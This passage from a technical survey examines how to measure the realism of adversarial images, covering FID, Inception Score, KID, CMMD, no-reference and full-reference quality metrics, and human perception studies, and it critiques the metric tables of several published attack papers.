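When attacked images are compared with their own originals, FID reflects how little the attack changed them more than how real they look. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, ran PGD on 1,000 images from the same benchmark with a limit of 16/255, at which the added noise is often visible. The attacked images scored 40.9, well below the 57.8 for untouched photographs in the other study. The most likely explanation is that the researchers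 compared the attacked images with their own originals.

A similar choice arises for synthesised images. Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025) present *VENOM*, an attack built on a text-to-image model that pauses as soon as the image fools the victim and resumes if later denoising undoes the effect. They generated 2,330 images for 466 ImageNet classes with each of four attacks, all on Stable Diffusion. They generated the reference images from the same prompts and starting noise with the attack switched off. The FIDs were 14.5 for VENOM, 21.3 for AdvDiffuser, 27.8 for SD-NAE and 34.3 for AdvDiff.

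These numbers measure how far each attack moved the generator's output, but not whether the output looks like a photograph, since any flaw of Stable Diffusion appears in both sets. They don't separate usable images from broken ones either. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues judged that SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser produce invalid images in nearly half of cases, yet both have a better FID than AdvDiff. To assess realism, an evaluator also needs the FID against real photographs for both the attacked images and the control.

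Comparing with a separate set of photographs removes the built-in advantage of light edits, but it also misses large changes to individual pictures. In Chen, Cheng and colleagues' comparison, ACA has the best FID of the baselines even though it inserts an extra aircraft into one photograph and redraws the scenery in others. NatADiff, which never starts from a photograph, scores only 0.7 worse than DiffAttack (Chen), which stays close to its originals.

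In Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues' results for edited photographs, AdvDiff had the lowest FID, at 34.5, against 36.4 for VENOM and 55.8 for DiffAttack (Chen). But its LPIPS, a full-reference score on which lower means more alike, was 0.71, compared with 0.14 for the other two. Chen, Cheng and colleagues measured 0.74 between benchmark photographs and NatADiff images, which are different pictures of the same class. The AdvDiff images therefore seem to have had almost nothing in common with the original photographs, although Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues describe the edits from every attack as nearly identical to the originals. The AdvDiff row may contain an error that would not be apparent from FID alone.

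### Attacks that also mislead Inception

FID relies on the features of a classifier, Inception, and adversarial images are designed to disturb classifiers. An attack aimed at ResNet-50 may also shift Inception's features, so FID can rise without any visible loss of quality. An attacker can also target Inception directly. Alfarra and colleagues showed in 2022 that imperceptible pixel changes can substantially alter both FID and the older Inception Score.

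The Inception Score is even more exposed because it uses Inception's class predictions. For an image $x$, let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probabilities that Inception assigns to the classes, and let $p(y)$ be their average over all generated images. The score is

$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right]\right),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The score is high when Inception is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. It needs no reference set, and its maximum is the number of classes.

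For a set with two classes in equal numbers, the Inception Score is 2, the maximum, if Inception is certain about every image. If an invisible perturbation makes it only 80% sure of each one, the divergence falls to $0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$ and the score to about 1.21, although the images look the same. If the attack instead makes Inception confidently swap the two classes, the score stays at 2. A low score may therefore reflect the attack's effect on Inception, and a high score does not mean that the images show the intended content.

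Dai and colleagues noticed the first effect and warn that transferability, the tendency of an attack to fool classifiers that it did not target, heavily affects the Inception Score. Their results support this in part. The ordinary version of AdvDiff fooled Inception v3 with 14.9% of its images and scored 343.8. The untargeted version, which accepts any wrong class, fooled it with 42.7% and scored 220.8. DiffAttack fooled Inception v3 slightly more often, with 43.9% of its images, but scored higher, at 264.3. Transfer is therefore not the only thing that lowers the score, and the untargeted images may also be of lower quality, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge.

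The results of Dai, Zhang and colleagues suggest that FID has the same weakness. They compared seven attacks that make images on ResNet-50 under the same pixel limit and then try them on other models. FID rises in the same order as the attacks' average success rate across models including Inception v3, from 40.9 for PGD (32% success) to 143.2 for the strongest attack (96%). Pixel damage does not follow this order. For example, MDCSMEF left its images closer to the originals than the older MI-FGSM did, with an LPIPS of 0.214 against 0.289 and a smaller average pixel error, but its FID was 112.3 against 59.9.

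Part of that gap may come from visible patterns that LPIPS underweights, since the paper does not isolate the effect on Inception. An evaluator could isolate it by perturbing a set of photographs to target Inception alone and measuring how much FID rises. Chen, Cheng and colleagues face a related problem. Inception v3 is one of the eleven models they attack, so one of the eleven FIDs in each average comes from images optimised against the same type of network that computes the score.

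### Why scores from different papers do not compare

The pages of three studies give FIDs for the same attack, DiffAttack (Chen), and the values differ by a factor of three.

| Study | Images that the attack edited | FID of DiffAttack | FID of unattacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Cheng and colleagues | benchmark photographs | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues | benchmark photographs | 55.8 | not given |
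| Dai and colleagues | output of a latent diffusion model | 20.5 | 12.3 |

Scores can be meaningfully compared between two rows of the same study's table, or between an attack and the unattacked images that went through the same steps. The first two rows here come from studies that used different classifiers to generate the attacks, and probably different reference statistics and numbers of images. Comparing these rows would wrongly suggest that DiffAttack makes images more realistic than untouched photographs.

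Inception accepts only one image size, so every image must be resized first, and the choice of resizing software can change the FID. A program that shrinks an image by dropping some pixels, without averaging neighbours, creates jagged edges and false patterns, an effect called aliasing. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes work by Parmar and colleagues, who found that common software libraries resize images differently and that this can lead to vastly different FIDs. They published a standard procedure and a program, cleanfid, that implements it.

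Resizing can also weaken an adversarial perturbation, so two programs given the same file may pass images with different perturbations to Inception. Dai, Zhang and colleagues call FID sensitive to preprocessing and sample size on small adversarial sets, and it was the least consistent of their nine measures. When they added to PGD a component designed to make perturbations less visible, the other eight measures improved, but FID worsened from 40.9 to 42.5.

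A paper should recompute every score instead of copying values from earlier papers. It should run all attacks, the controls and the untouched photographs through one program with one set of reference statistics, and publish those statistics.

### Kernel distances

Other measures address particular weaknesses of FID, and none addresses all of them. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) keeps Inception's features but drops the assumption that the mean and covariance describe the whole distribution. It relies on a kernel, a function $k(x, y)$ that gives a similarity for any two feature vectors. The distance is

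$$\text{KID} = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two different images from the reference set and $y$ and $y'$ are two different adversarial images. If both sets come from the same distribution, a pair within one set is on average as similar as a pair across sets, and the result is zero.

The usual kernel is $k(x, y) = (x^\top y / d + 1)^3$, with $d = 2{,}048$ features. With a single feature, multiplying out the cube shows what it compares:

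$$\text{KID} = 3(\Delta m_1)^2 + 3(\Delta m_2)^2 + (\Delta m_3)^2,$$

where $\Delta m_1$, $\Delta m_2$ and $\Delta m_3$ are the differences between the two sets in the average of the feature, its square and its cube. The cube makes KID sensitive to lopsided distributions. An attack that leaves most images alone and badly damages a few could shift the third average a good deal, even where the mean and variance stay similar. In the example with means 0 and 0.5 and standard deviations 1 and 1.2, KID is 7.4 if both distributions are bell curves. FID was 0.29, so the two scales have nothing to do with each other.

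KID's main advantage on 1,000 images is its lack of small-sample bias. Its estimate averages the kernel over pairs of different images, and the expected value does not depend on the number of images. Two samples of photographs from the same source score around zero, sometimes slightly below it. The estimate still varies from sample to sample, and Chong and Forsyth suggest that this relatively high variance is why few researchers had adopted KID. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) mentions an empirical comparison of older GAN measures in which KID outperformed both FID and the Inception Score. KID uses the same Inception features as FID, so it cannot help where an attack disturbs them.

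CMMD (Jayasumana et al., 2024) also replaces the features, taking them from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. It uses the kernel $\exp(-\lVert x - y \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With unlimited data, CMMD can detect any difference between two feature distributions, not only differences in their first three moments. CLIP's features also cover more than the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which helps when the images contain objects or scenes outside those classes.

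### Other features

An evaluator can also keep the FID formula and replace only the Inception network. Stein and colleagues (2023) collected human judgements of images from many generators and found that no existing score closely matched those judgements. Scores based on Inception rated diffusion models as less realistic than people did, so they may understate the quality of diffusion images when an evaluator compares GAN attacks with diffusion attacks. Stein and colleagues recommended using features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels.

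Replacing Inception's features with those of CLIP or DINOv2 does not remove the sample bias. The version of DINOv2 that Stein and colleagues recommend has 1,024 features, so 1,000 images still give a rank-deficient covariance matrix. Adversarial perturbations can also mislead CLIP and DINOv2. Attacks on ImageNet classifiers probably affect them less than they affect Inception, but an evaluator should check this for each attack, for example by computing the same distance with two unrelated networks. If an attack scores badly with Inception's features and well with DINOv2's, it may have transferred to Inception, and people need to look at the images.

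### Precision, recall, density and coverage

A single distance does not show whether the adversarial images are poor or merely too alike, so evaluators also measure precision and recall. In the common version by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2019), the evaluator draws a sphere around each reference image in feature space, just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour in the reference set. Precision is the share of adversarial images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of reference images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the adversarial images.

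Dai and colleagues report similar FIDs for U-GAN on BigGAN (25.4) and AdvDiffuser (26.8), but the two methods differ in precision and recall. AdvDiffuser has more than twice the recall (0.75 against 0.35), so it covers much more variety. Its precision is lower (0.70 against 0.81), so more of its images are unlike any real one. The lower precision matters more for an attack that needs every image to pass as a photograph.

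One odd photograph in the reference set can inflate precision, because it lies far from its neighbours and so gets a huge sphere that may contain many poor images. Naeem and colleagues (2020) proposed density and coverage as replacements. Density counts the reference spheres that contain each adversarial image, averages the counts over the images, and divides by the number of neighbours used to set the radius. An image therefore adds more in a region crowded with reference images than inside a single oversized sphere, and the score can exceed 1. Coverage is the share of reference spheres that contain at least one adversarial image. Because it uses only spheres around real images, a few strange adversarial images cannot inflate it.

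All four scores can mislead if the reference set contains the source photographs. A lightly edited image lies close to its original, usually inside that original's sphere, so precision and coverage are high whether or not the edit is visible. The scores also work poorly on 1,000 ImageNet images, which provide only about one photograph per class. The third-nearest neighbour of a mushroom is usually a picture of something else, so the spheres are large enough that an obviously damaged mushroom can still fall inside one. With so few images, a kernel distance is the better choice, reported with its variation over random subsets and the score of the untouched photographs.

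## Scoring single images with quality metrics

FID and similar metrics give one number for a whole set of images, so they cannot show which images are bad. Most papers on generated attacks therefore also report no-reference or full-reference scores for single images, usually averaged over a thousand or so. They often present a good average as evidence that people will not notice the attack, but how good that evidence is depends on what each score was fitted to.

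### Scores from pixel statistics

BRISQUE and NIQE, which Mittal, Bovik and colleagues developed, rely on a regularity in photographs. For each pixel value $I$ in a greyscale image, take the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the small window around it, and compute

$$\hat{I} = \frac{I - \mu}{\sigma + 1}.$$

In undamaged photographs, the histogram of $\hat{I}$ has much the same shape whatever the picture shows. Noise brings it closer to a normal distribution, and blur gives it a sharper peak. Both scores use 18 numbers to describe this histogram and the products of neighbouring values of $\hat{I}$ in four directions. They repeat this with the image at half size, which makes 36 features in total.

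BRISQUE uses a regression to convert the 36 features into a score, where lower is better. The regression was fitted to people's ratings of photographs damaged by noise, blur, transmission errors or one of two types of compression. These photographs had no melted hands or misplaced shadows, which are typical faults of generated images.

NIQE does not use ratings. Its developers computed the features for patches of 125 undamaged photographs and stored their mean $\nu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$. For a new image, the program computes $\nu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$ from its patches and returns the distance

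$$D = \sqrt{(\nu_1 - \nu_2)^\top \left(\frac{\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2}{2}\right)^{-1} (\nu_1 - \nu_2)}.$$

A lower score is again better. If a single feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the stored photographs, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2 in the new image, then $D = \sqrt{0.25/1.22} \approx 0.45$. Unlike FID, $D$ has no separate term for a difference in spread. If the new image's standard deviation rose to 3, $D$ would fall to 0.22. Damage that varies from patch to patch therefore raises $D$ less than the same average damage spread evenly.

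Subtracting the local mean also removes gradual changes in brightness across the image, and working in greyscale removes most changes in colour. These removals probably explain an odd result in Dai, Zhang and colleagues' comparison of seven pixel-limited attacks. The table lists four of the attacks. LF measures the change in the slowly varying part of the image, and lower values are better.

| Attack | NIQE (lower is better) | CLIP-IQA (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | LF |
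|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.29 | 0.552 | 0.155 | 0.0164 |
| MI-FGSM | 13.08 | 0.513 | 0.289 | 0.0228 |
| MDCSMEF | 7.08 | 0.542 | 0.214 | 0.0222 |
| OPS | 6.75 | 0.526 | 0.293 | 0.0337 |

OPS has the best NIQE score of the seven attacks, but PGD's images score better than those of OPS on all eight of the study's other measures, including FID. OPS also changes the slowly varying part of the image more than any other attack, and NIQE is barely affected by that kind of change.

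The metrics also disagreed when Dai, Zhang and colleagues modified MI-FGSM with a penalty on its noise. Penalising the sum of all pixel changes instead of the largest single change improved NIQE from 10.36 to 7.68, but worsened LPIPS from 0.198 to 0.241 and CLIP-IQA from 0.546 to 0.529. These attacks do not use a generative model, but NIQE is calculated the same way for any image.

### Scores learned from people's ratings

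Most newer no-reference metrics are neural networks that predict human ratings. NIMA predicts the distribution of human votes on a scale from 1 to 10. Its score is the mean predicted vote, $\sum_k k\,p_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted share of votes for $k$. Attack papers use the version trained on AVA, a collection of about 250,000 pictures from online photography contests. Contest voters reward composition, light and an interesting subject as well as sharpness.

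HyperIQA, MUSIQ and TReS mostly learned from ratings of technical quality, such as those in KonIQ-10k, for which crowd workers rated about 10,000 ordinary internet photographs. They differ in how they process the image:

- HyperIQA first extracts the picture's content and uses it to set the weights of a small scoring network, so that the same blur can count differently in a sky and in a face.
- MUSIQ processes the picture at its own size along with shrunken copies, which avoids cropping it or squashing it into a square.
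- TReS combines two types of network. Its training also rewards it for ranking pictures in the right order and for giving a picture and its mirror image the same score.

CLIP-IQA needs no quality ratings. It uses CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions, to measure the picture's similarity to two opposed prompts, "Good photo." and "Bad photo.". With similarities $s_1$ and $s_2$, the score is

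$$\frac{e^{100 s_1}}{e^{100 s_1} + e^{100 s_2}}.$$

If the similarities are equal, the score is 0.5. If they are 0.22 and 0.21, it is 0.73, so a tiny shift in CLIP's features can change the score a lot.

| Score | What its developers fitted it to | Better |
|---|---|---|
| NIQE | 125 undamaged photographs, without ratings | lower |
| BRISQUE | ratings of photographs with five kinds of damage | lower |
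| NIMA | votes in photography contests (AVA version) | higher |
| MUSIQ | quality ratings or contest votes, depending on the version | higher |
| HyperIQA, TReS | quality ratings | higher |
| CLIP-IQA | pictures and their captions, without ratings | higher |

A paper should name the version of each metric it uses, because MUSIQ trained on KonIQ-10k and MUSIQ trained on AVA measure different things on different scales. The people who rated the images in these datasets did not judge whether a picture was an unmodified photograph, so a polished computer rendering may score higher than a real phone photo that is dim and blurred.

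### Attacked images that outscore the photographs

The clearest evidence that these scores do not measure authenticity comes from *SCA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The paper's attack, also called SCA, changes a photograph's diffusion latent, as ACA does, but is designed to preserve the picture better. It stores the noise for every denoising step in a form that reconstructs the photograph, and it gives the diffusion model a detailed caption written by a multimodal language model. Pan and colleagues attacked the 1,000 benchmark photographs with SCA and nine other methods and rated the results with five learned scores, where higher is better. The table lists six of the attacks. AdvST works by style transfer, ColorFool and NCF change colours, and tAdv changes textures.

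| Images | NIMA (AVA) | HyperIQA | MUSIQ (AVA) | MUSIQ (KonIQ) | TReS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photographs | 5.15 | 0.667 | 4.07 | 52.66 | 82.01 |
| ACA | 5.54 | 0.691 | 4.37 | 56.08 | 85.11 |
| SCA | 5.32 | 0.691 | 4.47 | 58.62 | 82.05 |
| AdvST | 5.12 | 0.679 | 3.99 | 56.33 | 79.21 |
| NCF | 4.96 | 0.634 | 3.87 | 50.33 | 74.10 |
| ColorFool | 5.24 | 0.662 | 4.05 | 52.27 | 78.54 |
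| tAdv | 4.83 | 0.525 | 3.78 | 44.71 | 67.07 |

ACA and SCA images beat the untouched photographs on all five scores, AdvST images on two, and ColorFool images on one. The scores therefore don't measure authenticity, since no adversarial image is more authentic than an untouched photograph. The photographs get middling marks, which leaves plenty of room for other images to score higher.

Pan and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that ACA and SCA use Stable Diffusion, which is good at producing attractive pictures. The other, from the ACA paper, is that the scorers were often trained on aesthetic collections containing many pictures retouched in programs such as Photoshop. An attack that works like image editing may therefore score higher because its images look edited.

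The retouching explanation is plausible for the two scores fitted to AVA, but less so for the others. SCA's largest gain over the photographs, about 11%, is on the version of MUSIQ fitted to KonIQ-10k, a collection of quality ratings. Passing a photograph through a diffusion model may also remove grain and compression marks, which would raise a quality score. AdvST also gained on the KonIQ-10k version of MUSIQ, so an attack probably doesn't need Stable Diffusion to outscore the photographs.

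The table lacks an unattacked control, which would help to separate these explanations. If the photographs scored 52, the control 60 and the attacked images 57, the diffusion model would have added eight points and the attack would have removed three. Without the control, the attack would seem to have improved the photographs by five points.

The table also has no margins of error. Since every attack edits the same photographs, an evaluator can subtract each photograph's score from that of its attacked copy and average the differences. If these differences had a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error over 1,000 photographs would be about 0.6 points either way. SCA's lead of almost 6 points on the KonIQ version of MUSIQ would then be very unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead of 0.04 on TReS could easily be.

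Adversarial images meant to pass as photographs should score about the same as real photographs. An average well above theirs is as much a departure as one well below it. The spread of scores should also be similar, because real collections contain bad pictures, and a set in which every image scores well is unusual even if its average is right.

### Comparing an edited image with its original

Full-reference scores are the natural tool for source fidelity. The oldest in common use, PSNR, depends only on the average squared difference between pixels. SSIM compares small windows of the two images. For a window with means $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$,

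$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)},$$

where $C_1 = 0.0001$ and $C_2 = 0.0009$ for pixel values between 0 and 1. The score for the image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

If an attack brightens an image window from a mean of 0.5 to 0.6 and changes nothing else, SSIM stays at 0.98. If it instead redraws a patch of grass with different blades, keeping the mean and a variance of 0.01, the covariance with the original drops to about zero and SSIM to 0.04. People might notice the first change and miss the second. Diffusion attacks often redraw fine texture, so SSIM penalizes them heavily.

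LPIPS compares the features that the two images produce inside a classifier such as AlexNet or VGG:

$$\text{LPIPS} = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left(\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}^{\,l}_{0,hw}\right) \right\rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw}$ and $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{0,hw}$ are the normalised features of the two images at one position in layer $l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of that layer, and $w_l$ weights each feature. The developers showed people a small image patch and two altered versions of it, asked which version was closer to the original, and fitted the weights to the answers. Lower scores are better.

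DISTS also uses classifier features, but it measures texture and structure separately. For texture, it compares each feature's average over the whole image, which hardly changes when an attack redraws grass as different grass. For structure, it uses the position-by-position correlation, which does change. The balance between the two was fitted to match human quality ratings and to give low distances between samples of the same texture. DISTS therefore suits diffusion edits better than SSIM does, though papers on unrestricted attacks report it less often.

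Pan and colleagues' results show how far these scores can diverge. The last column is the similarity between CLIP's features for the attacked image and the original. Pan and colleagues call this the CLIP score, but other papers use that name for how well an image matches its prompt.

| Attack | SSIM (higher is better) | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | CLIP similarity (higher is better) |
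|---|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 0.992 | 20.0 | 0.270 | 0.840 |
| tAdv | 0.988 | 19.0 | 0.238 | 0.837 |
| ColorFool | 0.936 | 9.8 | 0.510 | 0.845 |
| NCF | 0.814 | 14.4 | 0.319 | 0.885 |
| ACA | 0.514 | 11.0 | 0.597 | 0.744 |
| SCA | 0.816 | 20.6 | 0.136 | 0.890 |

SCA is the best of the ten attacks on three of the measures but seventh on SSIM. ColorFool has a high SSIM, but its PSNR corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 83 out of 255. Many programs compute SSIM on greyscale images, where a change of hue barely shows if brightness stays about the same. If Pan and colleagues did so, that would explain why ColorFool's SSIM is high despite its large pixel error. SSIM can therefore be nearly useless as evidence of fidelity for attacks that recolour a picture.

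ACA has the worst SSIM, LPIPS and CLIP similarity of the ten attacks, but the best NIMA and TReS. It produces attractive pictures that differ greatly from the original photographs. The texture attack tAdv has the third-best SSIM but the worst result on all five no-reference scores. Either attack could rank near the top or at the bottom in a paper that reported only one kind of score.

These scores work best for comparing settings of one attack on the same photographs. Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of guiding the diffusion model during their attack. Adaptive-target guidance steers each denoising step towards the class that the victim currently ranks second, while target-search guidance makes a small change to the numerical form of the prompt. The comparison is fair because ResNet-50's accuracy was similar under both, at 13.9% for adaptive-target guidance and 12.8% for target-search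 guidance. Target-search guidance scored better on LPIPS (0.112 against 0.133), SSIM (0.683 against 0.664) and FID (59.9 against 63.6). When the researchers mixed the two in varying proportions, LPIPS rose each time they increased the share of adaptive-target guidance.

Part of an LPIPS score such as 0.112 comes from the diffusion model's imperfect reconstruction of the photograph. The comparison doesn't include a control image reconstructed without the attack, so how much the attack contributes is unknown.

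### Synthesised images have no original

NatADiff generates images from a class label, so they have no clean reference, as Chen, Cheng and colleagues point out. A benchmark photograph of the same class can't stand in for one, since even two genuine photographs of different sharks would probably get a poor LPIPS score. The weights in LPIPS come from judgements about altered copies of the same patch, so the score has no clear meaning for pictures with different content.

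The per-image scores in Dai and colleagues' AdvDiff paper may include comparisons of this kind. They acknowledge that unrestricted attacks have no ground-truth image, but they report LPIPS and SSIM without naming the reference image. They also ran AutoAttack, a group of strong pixel-limited attacks, with a limit of 8/255.

| Attack | LPIPS (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | BRISQUE (lower is better) | TReS (higher is better) |
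|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.72 | 0.21 | 34.4 | 69.8 |
| U-GAN on BigGAN | 0.50 | 0.32 | 19.4 | 80.3 |
| AdvDiffuser | 0.21 | 0.84 | 18.9 | 75.6 |
| DiffAttack | 0.15 | 0.75 | 22.6 | 67.8 |
| AdvDiff | 0.03 | 0.96 | 18.1 | 82.1 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 0.14 | 0.85 | 16.2 | 76.8 |

The AutoAttack row cannot be a comparison of attacked images with their own originals. Random noise of plus or minus 8/255 leaves SSIM at about 0.48 even in a blank window, and much higher in windows with some texture, so an average of 0.21 is implausible. Dai, Zhang and colleagues measured an LPIPS of only 0.155 for PGD at twice the limit. Either the table contains an error, or the AutoAttack images were compared with different pictures.

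AdvDiff's LPIPS of 0.03 means that its images are almost identical to their references. Since the attack starts from noise, each reference is most likely the picture the generator makes from the same noise without the attack. This is a legitimate use of a full-reference score on synthesised images, but a good score does not show that the images are realistic, and neither does a good FID measured against such pictures. The low LPIPS also fits Collins and colleagues' finding that this kind of guidance amounts to a small constrained perturbation. AutoAttack's row evidently uses a different comparison, so the LPIPS and SSIM columns cannot be used to rank the six methods.

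The no-reference metrics avoid this problem but have others. U-GAN on BigGAN has the second-highest TReS despite its poor LPIPS and SSIM. Dai and colleagues take this contrast as further evidence of flipped labels, since the GAN can generate a clean image of the wrong class. That explanation is reasonable, but ACA shows the same contrast in Pan and colleagues' results, and an image's content can change a lot without changing its class. Only a label vote can show whether the class changed.

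BRISQUE and TReS also rank the attacks differently. DiffAttack's images score much better than AutoAttack's on BRISQUE but slightly worse on TReS. The untargeted AdvDiff has the best BRISQUE but only the third-best TReS. Dai and colleagues report FID for the generators without any attack, but not BRISQUE or TReS, so the table doesn't show whether AdvDiff's TReS of 82.1 is better or worse than the latent diffusion model's own score. Comparing it with the 82.01 that Pan and colleagues measured for photographs would not help, because the image sets differ and the versions of TReS may differ too.

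### When the attack also affects the scorer

A learned quality score comes from a neural network, so it can be attacked in the same way as a classifier. Someone with access to the scorer can calculate which small pixel changes raise its output and use them to improve the score without improving the picture. LPIPS, DISTS and CLIP-IQA also depend on network features and have the same weakness.

This can also happen by accident. If a scorer computes features $\phi(x)$ and then a quality value $q = w \cdot \phi(x)$, an attack on a classifier with similar features shifts them by some amount $\delta$ and changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. This change can be positive or negative, so the attack may score better or worse than it should. The standard versions of HyperIQA and TReS both start from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which is also the most common victim model. Dai and colleagues used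 ResNet-50 as their default target, so part of the range in TReS scores from 67.8 to 82.1 may come from this effect rather than from visible differences.

A score is more likely to mislead if the attack uses it in its search. An attack that minimises LPIPS while fooling the victim will find images with low LPIPS, including some that look worse than their scores suggest. A low LPIPS is then mainly evidence that the search worked. Evaluators should judge such an attack with a score it did not use, preferably one based on an unrelated network.

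BRISQUE and NIQE do not use a neural network, so an attack on a classifier cannot transfer to them as it can to a neural metric. But they are easy to game, since adding faint grain to an overly smooth image can bring its pixel statistics closer to those of photographs.

One way to check for a leak is to apply the same slight resizing or compression to the attacked images and the unattacked control, then score both again. These changes usually weaken an adversarial perturbation but barely alter the picture. If the attacked images' score moves much more than the control's, the perturbation was probably affecting the scorer.

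### The rows that every table needs

A table of image scores should always have a row for real photographs and a row for the unattacked control. The photographs should show the same classes as the generated images, in similar proportions, because aesthetic scores in particular depend on the subject.

The difference in score between the photographs and the control comes from the generative model, and the difference between the control and the attacked images comes from the attack. If the control scores much worse than the photographs and the attack worsens the score only slightly, a better generator would help more than a gentler attack. If the control scores better than the photographs, the attacked images can also score better than the photographs but worse than the control, as in the invented example with 52, 60 and 57.

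Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues put such a control in the top row of their visual comparison, so readers can see which faults each attack introduced. Their label selection also shows why the control row should include the victim's accuracy. They checked whether ResNet-50 recognised the images generated from ImageNet labels, and dropped labels that confused the generator, such as "drake" and "black widow". ResNet-50 classified only 40% of the unattacked images correctly with all labels, and 72% with the remaining 466. More than a quarter of the control images would therefore still count as fooling it without any attack.

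Resizing and saving the images in every row the same way is especially important for NIQE and BRISQUE, because these scores measure relationships between neighbouring pixels, which resizing changes.

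## Asking people whether an image looks real

The learned quality scores imitate people who rated noise, blur or beauty, so to find out whether people take an adversarial image for a photograph, an evaluator has to ask them. How to interpret their answers depends on the design of the study. If raters see an original and its attacked copy side by side and choose the more realistic one, choosing the copy 50% of the time means that they cannot tell the two apart. If they judge one image at a time and call 50% of the attacked images real, they usually can tell, because they call more than half of unaltered photographs real.

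### Two images side by side

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used the side-by-side design to test stAdv, an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. A Mechanical Turk worker saw an adversarial image next to its original for two seconds, then had unlimited time to say which had looked more realistic. The study covered 600 images and collected 2,740 answers from 93 workers, each limited to 50 trials.

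Workers in Xiao and colleagues' study chose the adversarial image as the real one in 47.01% of trials, with a margin of error of 1.96 percentage points. Guessing would give 50%. The interval of roughly 45% to 49% excludes that figure, so workers did slightly better than chance, identifying the original in 53% of trials. This fits the paper's description of its images as almost indistinguishable from natural ones.

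Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, ran a similar test on the recolouring attack cAdv and the texture attack tAdv. Each pair appeared for three seconds, and workers had five minutes to answer. At least ten workers judged each pair. Bhattad and colleagues report average preferences for the adversarial image of 0.476 for cAdv and 0.433 for tAdv, and conclude that workers had a hard time telling the images apart. These figures are for the best-scoring version of each attack. The averages over the four versions tested of each attack are 0.453 and 0.419.

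The study also provides two reference points for those scores. BIM and CW, two attacks that change pixels very little, scored 0.497 and 0.506 (the paper's tables disagree about which score belongs to which attack). Invisible changes should score about 0.5. Bhattad and colleagues also made a deliberately rough version of BIM, whose largest pixel change averaged about 88/255, and workers still preferred the damaged image 33.2% of the time. Severe damage lowered the score only from about 0.50 to 0.33, and the score for the best version of tAdv fell about 40% as far.

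The test was probably so insensitive because of how the researchers formed the pairs. For each attack, they used 200 adversarial images and their 200 originals, but 600 different pairs. Matching every adversarial image with its own original gives only 200 pairs, so most pairs probably showed two unrelated pictures. The results for single classes also suggest this. For the mild version of BIM, workers preferred the adversarial image 75% of the time when it showed a merganser, a kind of duck, and 27% of the time when it showed a photocopier. Such a large difference would be very odd if the two pictures in a pair had been nearly identical. Workers seem to have liked ducks better than photocopiers, and this kind of preference hides the effect of the attack and moves its score towards 50%.

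An average of 50% can also hide differences that people see clearly. If raters always prefer the attacked version in half of the pairs and always prefer the original in the other half, the average is 50%. This could easily happen with diffusion edits, which sometimes make a dull photograph more attractive. A result of 60% is no better than 50%, because it shows that people can tell the versions apart and prefer the edited one. Evaluators should report the spread across pairs as well as the average.

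Showing raters the original next to its attacked copy also tests more than realism, because they can spot odd details by comparing the two. People who see the image in practice will not have the original, so this design is strict for edited images. It does not fit synthesised images, which have no original. The best substitute there is a photograph of the same class, much as Song and colleagues put generated digits beside real ones.

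### One image at a time

Showing a single image is closer to how people would come across it. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare its own attack, LTA, with DiffAttack (Chen) and two pixel-limited methods, GI-FGSM and P2FA. LTA compresses a photograph with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, then changes the compressed code until a stand-in classifier misclassifies the decoded image. It penalises but does not forbid pixel changes above 16/255, and it runs no denoising steps.

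Shaar and colleagues showed eight participants 50 images from each attack and 50 clean photographs, one at a time in random order, and asked, "Is this image original or modified?" They report the share of "original" answers, which they call the fooling rate.

| Images | Called original | Gap to clean photographs | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 91.5% | 0 | 0 |
| DiffAttack (Chen) | 57.0% | 34.5 points | 1.20 |
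| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 72.3 points | 2.24 |
| LTA | 19.0% | 72.5 points | 2.25 |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 80.0 points | 2.57 |

(The last two columns are calculations from the reported rates.)

The right baseline for DiffAttack's 57.0% fooling rate is the 91.5% of clean photographs that participants called original, not the 50% that the paper gives as chance level. A rate near or above 50% does not show that people cannot detect the images, because participants who guessed at random would have called about half of the clean photographs original too. If these participants had been unable to tell DiffAttack images from photographs, they would have called about 91.5% of both original. The result to explain is therefore the 34.5-point gap.

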